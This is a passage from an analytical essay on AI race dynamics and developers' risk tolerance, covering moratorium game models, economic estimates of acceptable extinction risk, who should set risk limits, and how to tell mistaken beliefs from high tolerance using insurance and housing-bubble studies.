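Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, often argue that each state would gain by breaking it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this argument with a model of two states that either race or pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible.

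The model produces four situations. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does, as developers do in the two-developer game when r exceeds 20.6. If they fear it too little, both race. In between, each may want to pause only if the other does, as in the coordination game. In the fourth situation, one state is ahead. The leader prefers to pause because it fears disaster and is likely to win anyway, but the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it and races. An agreement would then need to offer the weaker state something in return for pausing, since giving the leader stronger evidence of the danger would not change what the weaker state does.

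A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. So does moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, because a state that isn't sure it can win has less reason to gamble. The race is hardest to avoid when the states are almost level. As critics point out, a pause by America alone would help China, but this doesn't show that a mutual pause is against either state's interests.

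The paper, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, also claims that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on what governments believe and care about, and an American poll is little evidence of the Chinese government's views. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which may make pausing look better than it is, since one side could continue in secret.

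An agreement that leaves out a state further behind may only postpone the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following country. In one version, the follower continues until it has finished its own development and does no more safety work than before. One policy that slows the pace then lowers the modeled chance of a global catastrophe only from 99% to 90%.

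## When do developers differ in risk tolerance or values, and who should set the limit?

Differences in risk tolerance or values can lead one developer to accept several times as much risk as another, even if both agree on every probability and count every death.

### What chance of death is a tenfold rise in consumption worth?

Suppose AI will either multiply everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by ten or kill everyone. Without AI, everyone would go on living as they do now. The highest chance of death worth accepting depends on how much better life would be at ten times today's consumption. Economists express this with a utility function, u(c), which scores life at consumption c.

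Suppose death has a utility of 0, life at today's consumption (c = 1) has a utility of 6, and marginal utility at that point is 1, so 1% more consumption adds about 0.01. A year of life is then worth six times a year's consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, bases this ratio on American figures. A 40-year-old's life is typically valued at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

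People also differ in how quickly extra consumption loses value to them, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and if it is 3, an eighth. Suppose a coin toss doubles a person's consumption for life on heads and cuts it for life on tails. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 will accept the toss if tails cuts their consumption by less than half. With a risk aversion of 2 the limit is a third, and with 3 it is about a quarter.

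The matching utility functions are 6 + ln c, 7 − 1/c and 6.5 − 1/(2c²). A person accepts a chance of death x as long as (1 − x)·u(10) is at least 6, so the highest acceptable chance is

x = 1 − 6/u(10).

| Relative risk aversion | Score of life at ten times today's consumption | Highest acceptable chance of death | The same limit if AI brought infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certainty |
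| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

None of the three attitudes to the coin toss is unusual, but the boldest person accepts more than three times as much risk as the most cautious. The last column shows why. With logarithmic utility, more consumption always makes life noticeably better. With a risk aversion of 2, the score can never exceed 7, however rich people become, and with a risk aversion of 3 it can never exceed 6.5, so someone who already scores 6 has little left to gain.

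Wealth affects risk tolerance for the same reason. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 26% chance of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes ten times the average would accept only 1.3%. By this reasoning, AI executives, who are mostly very rich, should be more cautious than the public. If they accept more risk, they must want something from AI besides more consumption, or think the danger is smaller.

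### Jones's acceptable risks

In a 2024 journal article, the Stanford economist Jones asks when a social planner should use a dangerous AI. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The planner should run it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total chance of extinction is 4%.

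If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, none of these planners should start, because the ratio is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. A planner with logarithmic utility would go from 40 years of AI to none, so a small error in estimating the risk can matter more than a large difference in risk tolerance.

In a richer model, the planner must either adopt AI, which carries a one-time risk of extinction, or do without it forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

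| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and a 200-year life expectancy | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and a 200-year life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of these limits for consumption alone are lower than in the tenfold example because people would have grown richer anyway. If AI brings infinite consumption and no other benefit, accounting for ordinary growth halves the limit from 14% to 7% for someone with a risk aversion of 2, and cuts it to a third of its previous value for someone with a risk aversion of 3.

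The prospect of longer lives raises the extinction risk people will accept far more than the prospect of wealth does. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but Jones points out that extra years of life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". Someone who would refuse a 5% risk of extinction for any amount of wealth may accept a 25% risk for another century of life.

It is hard to tell from a risk estimate alone whether a developer is unusually bold, because how much risk is acceptable also depends on the expected benefits. In an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a person with a risk aversion of 2 would reject that risk if they expected only riches, but accept it if AI would also double life expectancy.

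That comparison considers only building AI now or never building it, but Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. He also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it leaves nobody to carry on. This is a disagreement about values, which measures of risk aversion don't capture.

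### People now alive and future generations

The largest value difference concerns whose lives count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

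(1 − x)·1,400 > 40,

which holds for any chance of extinction, x, below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to act has victims too.

The 97% figure assumes that each extra year of life is equally valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He therefore also uses a utility function from health economics, with a risk aversion of 0.26 towards years of life. In the simple comparison, this lowers the limit only to about 93%, because the potential gain in years is so large.

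In Bostrom's next model, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay, t, is

t = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is a person's annual chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the annual chance afterwards. If the fraction in brackets is below 1, they should launch at once. The table applies this formula to a risk that falls by a fifth each year. The last row counts the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans, and assumes that without superintelligence there is a 0.1% chance each year that something else wipes humanity out.

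| Whose survival counts | Best delay if the risk is now 10% | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | None | 2 years |
| People with 40 years left on average | 1 month | 7 years |
| Someone with 60 years left | 2 years | 9 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 14 years | 21 years |

The developers in the table all agree about the danger and how fast it is falling, but one who cares about humanity's survival would wait 14 years, while one who cares equally about everyone now alive would launch next month. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. He adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, because a technique that makes a launch somewhat safer can also lead an impatient developer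 to launch sooner.

The one-month figure overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes too high a death rate. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant annual risk, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is less than 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people), because most people are young enough to have decades left to live. With that rate, the same formula gives a delay of about five years. So even someone who cares only about people now alive can have good reason to wait.

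Life expectancy is also an incomplete measure of what living people want. Bostrom notes that one can read the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simple test would approve a launch certain to kill 96% of people if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve, so the test leaves out something people care about, perhaps fairness to those who die or the survival of their families. The mathematician Olle Häggström is in the older half of humanity, whose interests Bostrom thinks favour an earlier launch. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the argument accelerationism and says he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

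Bostrom left the interests of future generations out of his calculation, to be addressed in later work, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests treating the interests of existing people as one caucus in a "moral parliament", where other moral views also have votes. This seems the most sensible way to use Bostrom's result.

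Concern for future generations does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. If AI doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But the model includes no other way to extend lives. If medicine could double life expectancy a century later without superintelligence, most of the reason to take such a large risk would disappear.

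### Dread of a rival's victory

Some people accept a risk of extinction to stop a rival from winning. Suppose a person values their own side's victory at 1 and extinction at 0, and racing would raise their side's chance of winning from 40% to 60% if extinction is avoided. If they think a rival's victory would be half as bad as extinction, they should race at any added risk of extinction up to 12.5%. If they think it would be a hundredth as bad, the limit is 0.2%. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore choose opposite policies.

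American physicists faced this choice in 1942, when some of them worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Held strictly, that view would rule out any risk of extinction to win the war, but Compton later agreed to proceed if the chance was below about three in a million.

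People can sincerely dread a rival because of a doubtful belief about how it would behave. Someone who says that an authoritarian victory would be nearly as bad as extinction may be making a moral judgement, predicting permanent tyranny, or both, and evidence can test only the prediction.

### Would AI successors be an acceptable outcome?

A few prominent people in AI have suggested that machines replacing humanity might not be a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an account of a quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement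 learning (training AI through rewards), who asked an audience to consider whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life", even if AIs killed everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares take both men to be saying that human extinction is an acceptable side effect. That reading fits Sutton's words better than Page's, since Page spoke of a merger. A remark in an argument or a question to an audience is also weak evidence of how either man would act.

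Holding this view would greatly change how much risk a person accepts. In the tenfold example, a person with a risk aversion of 2 accepts up to a 13% chance that everyone dies, with death valued at 0. If that person thinks a world of AI successors would be worth 3, half as much as human life today, the limit rises to 23%. If the successors would be worth 6, any risk is acceptable, because the worst outcome would be no worse than the present. Such a person could have accurate beliefs about the danger and care deeply about the future, and stronger proof that AI would replace humanity would still not slow them down.

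### Why the boldest developer can set the risk for everyone

A single developer with unusual risk tolerance or values can change what all the others do. In Polborn's model, several developers each choose how tightly to restrain their technology. Looser restraints make a system stronger against rivals, but if the loosest system passes some unknown threshold, every developer dies. A developer that restrains its system more than its rivals do becomes weaker but no safer, because the danger depends only on the loosest system. It therefore loosens its restraints to match theirs, even if it fears catastrophe far more than they do.

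All the developers end up with the same restraints, and how loose these are depends on the preferences of the developer that values winning most. The others might prefer stricter restraints, but they cannot sustain them, because that developer would gain by loosening its own and the others would then gain by doing the same.

Polborn measures boldness by the value of winning, π, relative to the loss from a catastrophe. A developer with π = 0.1 accepts one extra percentage point of risk in return for ten more points' chance of winning. Another number, α, measures how decisive a small lead is. If one of two systems is 10% stronger, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe with two developers is

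1 / [1 + 4(1 + π/2)/(απ)],

where π belongs to the bolder developer.

| The two developers | Risk if a small lead matters moderately (α = 3) | Risk if a small lead is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious (π = 0.01) | 0.7% | 7% |
| One cautious, one bold (π = 0.1) | 7% | 42% |
| Both bold | 7% | 42% |

In the table, persuading two bold developers to become cautious cuts the risk by at least five sixths, but persuading only one of them doesn't reduce it at all. Stronger competition can raise the risk as much as boldness does, since two cautious developers in a nearly decisive contest run as much risk as two bold ones in a milder contest. Polborn finds that if a small lead is decisive enough, developers abandon all restraint, however little they value winning.

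These figures describe the safest outcome the developers can sustain. Total recklessness is also stable in the model, because no developer gains by being the only careful one. Polborn assumes that loosening restraints costs nothing, but real developers must pay for computing power and staff. If going faster is expensive, a developer that cares much less about winning may stay behind the leader, but the boldest developer still determines the risk for everyone.

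Polborn also finds that when no developer values winning more than survival, the risk is highest with two developers. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, it falls from 6.7% with two developers to 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. The risk falls because a developer's extra strength is less likely to beat many rivals, while its own death is just as bad for it however many others die. In Gan's model, by contrast, more competitors raise the risk because each developer counts a smaller share of the industry's losses.

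Even in Polborn's model, adding developers can increase the danger if they differ in risk tolerance. With two cautious developers, the risk is 0.7%, but adding one bold developer raises it to 6%. A larger group is more likely to include a developer who does not mind the danger, whereas under the unilateralist's curse it is more likely to include one who has badly underestimated it.

### Whose tolerance should bind?

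In a race, whoever is most willing to take risks tends to set the limit for everybody. Suppose the three people in the tenfold example, whose limits were 28%, 13% and 8%, must live with a single decision. If any one of them could launch the AI alone, it would go ahead at any risk up to 28%. A majority vote would allow it up to 13%, and a rule of unanimous consent would allow it only up to 8%.

The main argument for a public limit is that people should consent to the risks others impose on them. A mountaineer may climb in bad weather because he risks mostly his own life. Bostrom's surgical patient also chooses for himself, and a surgeon who thinks an operation is well worth the danger is not allowed to perform it on someone who refuses. An AI developer is making this kind of choice for 8 billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. Even if its judgement is sound, the developer has no authority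 to impose that judgement on them.

However, a pause on AI development, like extinction, would affect people who never agreed to it, including people dying of cancer who hope AI will help find a cure. Requiring everyone's consent would let the most cautious person on Earth decide for everyone else, so consent has to mean a fair procedure for reaching one decision. This favours having elected governments rather than company boards set the limit on risk, but it doesn't show in advance that the limit should be low.

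It is also unclear what limit the public would choose, because the official value of a life implies far more caution than Americans showed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output, less than $4,000 per person, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Policymakers value a life at $10 million, which would make avoiding a 0.3% risk of death worth $30,000 per person. Avoiding a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Either the pandemic response or the official valuation would justify large spending on AI safety if the risk were anything like 1%.

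Licensing is one way to enforce a public limit on risk. A legislature would set the highest acceptable risk, and a developer would have to convince an independent body that its system met that limit before training or releasing it. This would separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk there is, and the developer's own risk tolerance would decide neither. Bostrom thinks such rules might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria.

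Safety tests may be too imprecise to enforce a numerical limit on risk. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. If its risk did not change between tests, it would pass five in a row 33% of the time, and a system with a 10% risk would do so 59% of the time. Such tests would catch a terrible system but could not reliably show whether a moderately dangerous one was above or below a 10% limit, let alone a limit of one in a million. They would still be useful, because in Bostrom's model the best policy is to launch sooner when the tests go well and wait when they go badly, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

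The calculated risk came out slightly below Compton's limit of three in a million, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. They made this kind of error with the first hydrogen bomb he describes. Its explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated, because they had neglected the effect of one ingredient in the fuel. A public body that set a limit for AI would therefore also need rules about how much evidence a risk estimate requires.

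### Does caution cost more lives than it saves?

The strongest objection to public limits is that delaying superintelligence also leads to deaths, since about 0.8% of people now alive die each year. If superintelligence would end all deaths the day it arrived, and we count only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. The true threshold is lower because new treatments take time to develop and distribute, but it is still above zero. A pause during which safety research made no progress would only add to the deaths.

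Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards highly capable AI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. During that pause, researchers could study the actual system. He thinks an early pause would achieve less and might make people unwilling to pause again later. However, developers would have to stop when the prize was closest. Bostrom notes that a leader could safely use up its lead on extra precautions, but that current leads are only a few months.

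He also lists ways governments could make things worse. They might exempt military projects from a pause, which would move the work to less open institutions, or they might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, making AI progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. A short pause might also become permanent. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a little longer. These objections bear on how governments should design a limit and when they should lift it, but they do not give a developer the right to choose the risk for everyone else.

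Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The ability to slow down is only useful if somebody has the authority to decide when to do it.

A national government is an imperfect choice for that role. American voters could accept or refuse a risk to themselves, but about 95% of the people who would die in an extinction live in other countries, and future generations can't vote anywhere. Jones and Bostrom conclude that poorer people have more to gain from a gamble on AI and less to lose. So if the benefits would reach people in a poor country, a limit that suits a rich country may be too strict for them. An international body could represent more of those affected, though its members would first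 have to agree on how to count their votes.

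## How can an observer tell the three causes apart?

Developers can take the same risk for different reasons. In the earlier formula for a developer without rivals, the chosen risk depends on the product of m (belief), s (cost share) and w (the weight given to a loss). If the best level of risk is 1% and the developer runs 16%, the product is 1/16. A developer would run that 16% risk if it matched the planner except that it believed the danger was a sixteenth of its true size, counted only a sixteenth of the damage, or minded the damage a sixteenth as much.

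Watching them for longer may not help. If the benefits of speed doubled, all three developers would double the risk they take.

Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so economists usually assume what people expect. He thinks it would be better to ask people how likely they think different outcomes are.

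### The same problem in insurance

Suppose a household faces a 5% chance of losing $10,000. The average loss is $500, but the household will pay up to $1,000 for full insurance. An observer can't tell from this choice alone whether the household thinks the chance of a loss is 10% and doesn't mind risk, or knows the chance is 5% and strongly dislikes risk.

A second offer can separate the two explanations. Suppose the insurer also sells a policy under which the customer pays the first $2,500 of any loss (the deductible). A household that doesn't mind risk but thinks the chance of a loss is 10% will pay $750, because the policy covers three quarters of the loss. By a standard formula for risk aversion, the household that dislikes risk will pay about $850, because the policy covers the part of the loss that household fears most. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) use a similar example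 in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* and prove that in simple cases a choice between two policies and no insurance can be enough to separate the explanations, if prices vary enough.

It is harder to tell a mistaken belief from a distorted reaction to a correct one. Suppose an insurer's records show a 3% chance of a claim, but a customer acts as if the chance were 7%. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, explain that the customer may believe the wrong number, or he may know the right one and give it too much weight in his decision, which psychologists call probability weighting. In a laboratory, researchers can rule out a mistaken belief by telling him the chance is 3%. Outside the laboratory, the two explanations predict the same behaviour if there is only one possible loss.

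Mistaken beliefs and probability weighting predict different behaviour when a person insures against two losses, such as damage to a car and damage to a home. A mistaken belief about the risk to the car stays the same whatever deductible the person chooses for the home. Under the usual theory of probability weighting, the weight on each loss depends on which of the two would cost more, and this pushes people towards equal deductibles. Barseghyan and his co-authors simulated 5,000 customers of each type. The correlation between a customer's two deductibles was 0.05 when customers misjudged the odds and 0.70 when they overweighted them. Because the customers were simulated, the result shows only that suitable data could separate the two explanations.

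Data on insurance customers suggest that mistaken beliefs don't fully explain how people respond to risk. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and O'Donoghue (2013) found that people choosing deductibles substantially overweighted the probability of a claim. Their main analysis covered 4,170 households, and ordinary risk aversion explained much less of the households' behaviour. Barseghyan, O'Donoghue and Lin Xu later offered people similar choices in an online survey, told them the true odds, and found that they overweighted the risk even more than the insurer's customers had. Insurance customers exaggerate small risks, whereas the worry about AI developers is that they play down a large one, but in both cases giving people the right number may not change what they do.

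Researchers can sometimes infer people's beliefs from repeated choices, without a survey. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that a researcher can in principle recover both people's expectations and their preferences from the decisions they make as their circumstances change. They apply the method to women's decisions about whether to work. The method requires estimating how often people in a given situation make each choice, which is hardly possible with the handful of companies that build frontier AI.

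Insurance researchers also have claims records, which let them estimate the true probability and compare it with customers' behaviour. Nobody has such records for an AI catastrophe. If the true risk run by the developer in the formula is 2% instead of 16%, m·s·w is 1/2 instead of 1/16, and there is much less recklessness to explain.

### Asking developers what they believe

A researcher following Manski's advice might ask drivers for the percentage chance that they will make a collision claim in the next year. Barseghyan and his co-authors report that people are willing and able to answer such questions, and that their answers are consistent with each other when the subject matters to their lives. But no one can directly check whether people hold the beliefs they report.

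If the developer that runs a 16% risk sincerely says it believes the risk is 8%, then m is 1/2 and s·w must be 1/8, which leaves only cost share and tolerance to tell apart. Drivers have little reason to mislead a researcher, but an AI company may understate the danger to avoid regulation, or overstate it to make its product seem powerful or to slow its rivals. If the developer privately believes 16% and says 8%, an observer who trusts the statement will wrongly attribute half of the risk to over-confidence, which played no part.

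### Did mortgage bankers foresee the housing crash?

What people do with their own money may be better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. The closest model for testing AI developers this way comes from the American housing bubble. House prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then dropped more than 30% by the end of 2011. Banks had fed the boom through securitisation, which means bundling home loans and selling investors claims on the repayments. Many people suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming and carried on because others would bear the losses.

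Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. A banker who buys a house bears much of the loss if its price falls, so her purchase should reflect her expectations about house prices, not her employer's incentives. In the formula, s is close to 1 for such a purchase.

The researchers sampled 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the securitisation industry's largest conference in 2006, and included extra people from the firms at the centre of the crisis. They compared these managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing. The first group was 400 financial analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms, and the researchers assumed they had similar attitudes to risk, so this comparison also holds w roughly constant. The second group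 was 400 lawyers from outside property law who were similar to the managers in age and location. The researchers used public records to find which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

| What managers who foresaw the crash should have done | What the managers did |
|---|---|
| Sold homes in 2004–2006 | Sold less often than the analysts in all three years |
| Avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones in 2004–2006 | Made 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners in 2005, against 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers |
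| Earned better returns over 2000–2010 | Earned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts and no more than the lawyers |
| Bought cheaper homes relative to their income during the boom | Paid 3.4 times their income on average, up from 3.2 before the boom, while the analysts went from 2.9 to 3.1 |

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse when trading their own homes than managers at firms that bought the securities, although the public most suspected the sellers of knowing the truth. Managers sold slightly more homes than analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the difference seems to have come mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

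The results suggest that the typical manager did not see the crash coming. Marginal Revolution's *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014) presented them as evidence against moral hazard, which means taking risks because others will bear the loss. Cheng and his co-authors are more careful, noting that a banker can believe prices will never fall and also have little incentive to check whether borrowers can repay, and that each problem makes the other worse.

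The study has several limits. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have hedged by betting against housing shares, although this would have been expensive and unreliable. The managers were not poor borrowers with risky loans, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought of the loans they were selling. They may also have been reasonable in missing the bubble, since even someone who used all the available information might not have spotted it. That would be ignorance, not a wrong belief in the sense used here. However, in a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had, which hints that better judgement was possible.

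The study also cannot show where the managers' optimism came from. Being paid to sell mortgages may have led them to believe that mortgages were sound. In that case, their belief was sincere, but bad incentives produced it.

### Four tests for an AI developer

Three hypothetical developers run a 16% risk, each because of just one of the three causes. One believes the risk is a sixteenth of its true size, one counts only a sixteenth of the loss, and one gives the loss a sixteenth of the weight the planner does. The first two rows of the table use the formula for a developer without rivals, and the other two are predictions about a developer with rivals.

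| Test | Wrong belief | External cost | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts evidence that well-informed outsiders already have | Risk falls from 16% to 1% | Risk stays at 16% | Risk stays at 16% |
| The developer must bear a further sixteenth of the total loss | Risk falls to 15% | Risk falls to 8% | Risk falls to 15% |
| Someone offers a limit that binds every rival | It will give up little to get the limit | It wants a limit that protects developers but resists a stricter one that protects outsiders | It will give up less than a cautious developer would |
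| The developer can keep its evidence secret | Private and public estimates agree | Private estimates are higher than public ones | Private and public estimates agree |

The evidence test works only with facts that a careful developer would already know, because alarming news that surprised everyone would make all three developers slow down. Motivated reasoning can also spoil the test, because a developer that explains the evidence away will stay at 16% and look like one that knew the danger all along. The same is true of a developer that believes the evidence but is afraid to slow down while its rivals keep going.

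The stake test works because the same extra stake matters most to a developer that had little at stake before. It doubles the loss that this developer counts but adds only a sixteenth to the loss the other two count. Governments could raise the stake through liability or compulsory insurance, and companies could make executives forfeit their shares after a serious accident. But a larger stake also gives an over-confident developer a reason to re-examine the evidence, so a developer that slows down may have had a wrong belief that its incentives had encouraged.

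The stake test hardly works for extinction, because the head of an AI company would die with everyone else anyway. Private conduct also reveals less than it did in the housing study. A banker who foresaw the crash could sell her house and rent, but no investment would benefit anyone after extinction. An engineer who stops saving for retirement may expect a catastrophe, or may expect AI to make everybody rich.

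None of these tests measures risk tolerance directly. In the earlier example with all three causes, correcting the developer's beliefs halves the risk, and an observer can infer m from that change. Making the developer count the whole loss then cuts the risk to 2%, from which the observer can infer s. He can attribute the remaining gap between 2% and 1% to tolerance only if he knows that 1% is the best level, which requires knowing how large the benefits of speed are. If the best level were 2%, the developer's tolerance would be the same as the planner's.

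A person's tolerance for risk might also show in their other decisions. Barseghyan and his co-authors describe a study in which Liran Einav and others examined six choices that employees made about insurance and retirement savings. Employees who took more risk in one choice tended to take more in the others. But even after allowing for differences between the kinds of choice, a single attitude to risk could explain all six decisions for only about 30% of the employees. An executive's taste for fast cars or risky investments is therefore weak evidence of how much danger they would accept from AI.

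### What an offer to bind every rival would reveal

To interpret a choice, an observer needs to know what the chooser thought the alternatives were. Barseghyan and his co-authors give the example of a gambler who bets $10 on black at roulette. He looks cautious compared with someone who bets on a single number, and reckless compared with someone who doesn't bet. Similarly, a developer that races may think the only alternative is to let a rival create the same danger. An offer that binds every developer adds the alternative that none of them creates it.

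The amount a developer would give up for such a limit helps identify why it races. In the two-developer game, when each racer adds 10 percentage points of risk, a limit on both raises each developer's payoff from 117 to 147. A developer that understands the danger should be willing to give up as much as 30 for the limit. One that thinks each racer adds only 1 point would give up no more than 3. A risk-tolerant developer that values its own survival at 25 instead of 100 would still give up 15, because a catastrophe would also destroy the prize. A very low bid therefore suggests a wrong belief more than high risk tolerance. A high bid from a developer that is currently racing suggests that it keeps racing because of its rivals.

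A developer's position in the race can distort its answer, since a limit suits the leader better than a developer that hopes to catch up. A developer can also support a pause in principle without giving anything up if it expects a rival to refuse. A signed promise that takes effect once every rival has signed would be better evidence, because the others could then hold the developer to it.

### Secrecy and private documents

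A developer that thinks its system is safe has little reason to hide its test results. One that knows the system is dangerous and expects others to bear the harm benefits from hiding the danger from regulators, courts and the public. It should also take more risk where nobody could trace the damage back to it. A developer that tolerates more risk may openly state the odds of harm and defend going ahead, though it may also keep quiet if it expects the public to forbid the project.

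Companies keep secrets for many reasons. Publishing test results can help rivals, and lawyers may advise against writing down any estimate of risk, even a low and honest one. A developer that avoids looking for danger will have no alarming documents to hide, so the absence of such documents does not prove it was careful.

Private messages can also mislead when they become public. Lawsuits after the housing crash uncovered emails in which bankers called their own mortgage securities garbage. Cheng and colleagues point out that these emails rarely came from top executives and that most were written by people who worked on the securities themselves. A banker could think the securities she sold were bad and still expect house prices in general to keep rising. An engineer's alarmed message about one AI system would likewise be poor evidence of what the head of the company believes about the risk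 of catastrophe.

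## What do developers' statements and conduct reveal about the cause?

Leaders of AI companies have estimated the chance of catastrophe, halted some of their own work and asked governments to restrain them, mostly in 2026. Most of these acts fit more than one of the three causes.

### How likely do leaders say a catastrophe is?

Yudkowsky and Soares collected most of the statements below in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evan Hubinger's comes from a post that Axios reported.

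| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Sam Altman, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI | 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 2023 | 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
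| Elon Musk of xAI | June 2025 | AI will "most likely" be good for humanity |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years |

These figures are not directly comparable, because Legg spoke of the first year after human-level AI, Hubinger of the next decade and Amodei of no particular period. Still, people who give figures this high have not overlooked the danger. Amodei's range is close to the 20% median of the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but about a hundred times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Whether he holds a wrong, overly pessimistic belief depends on which group read the evidence better.

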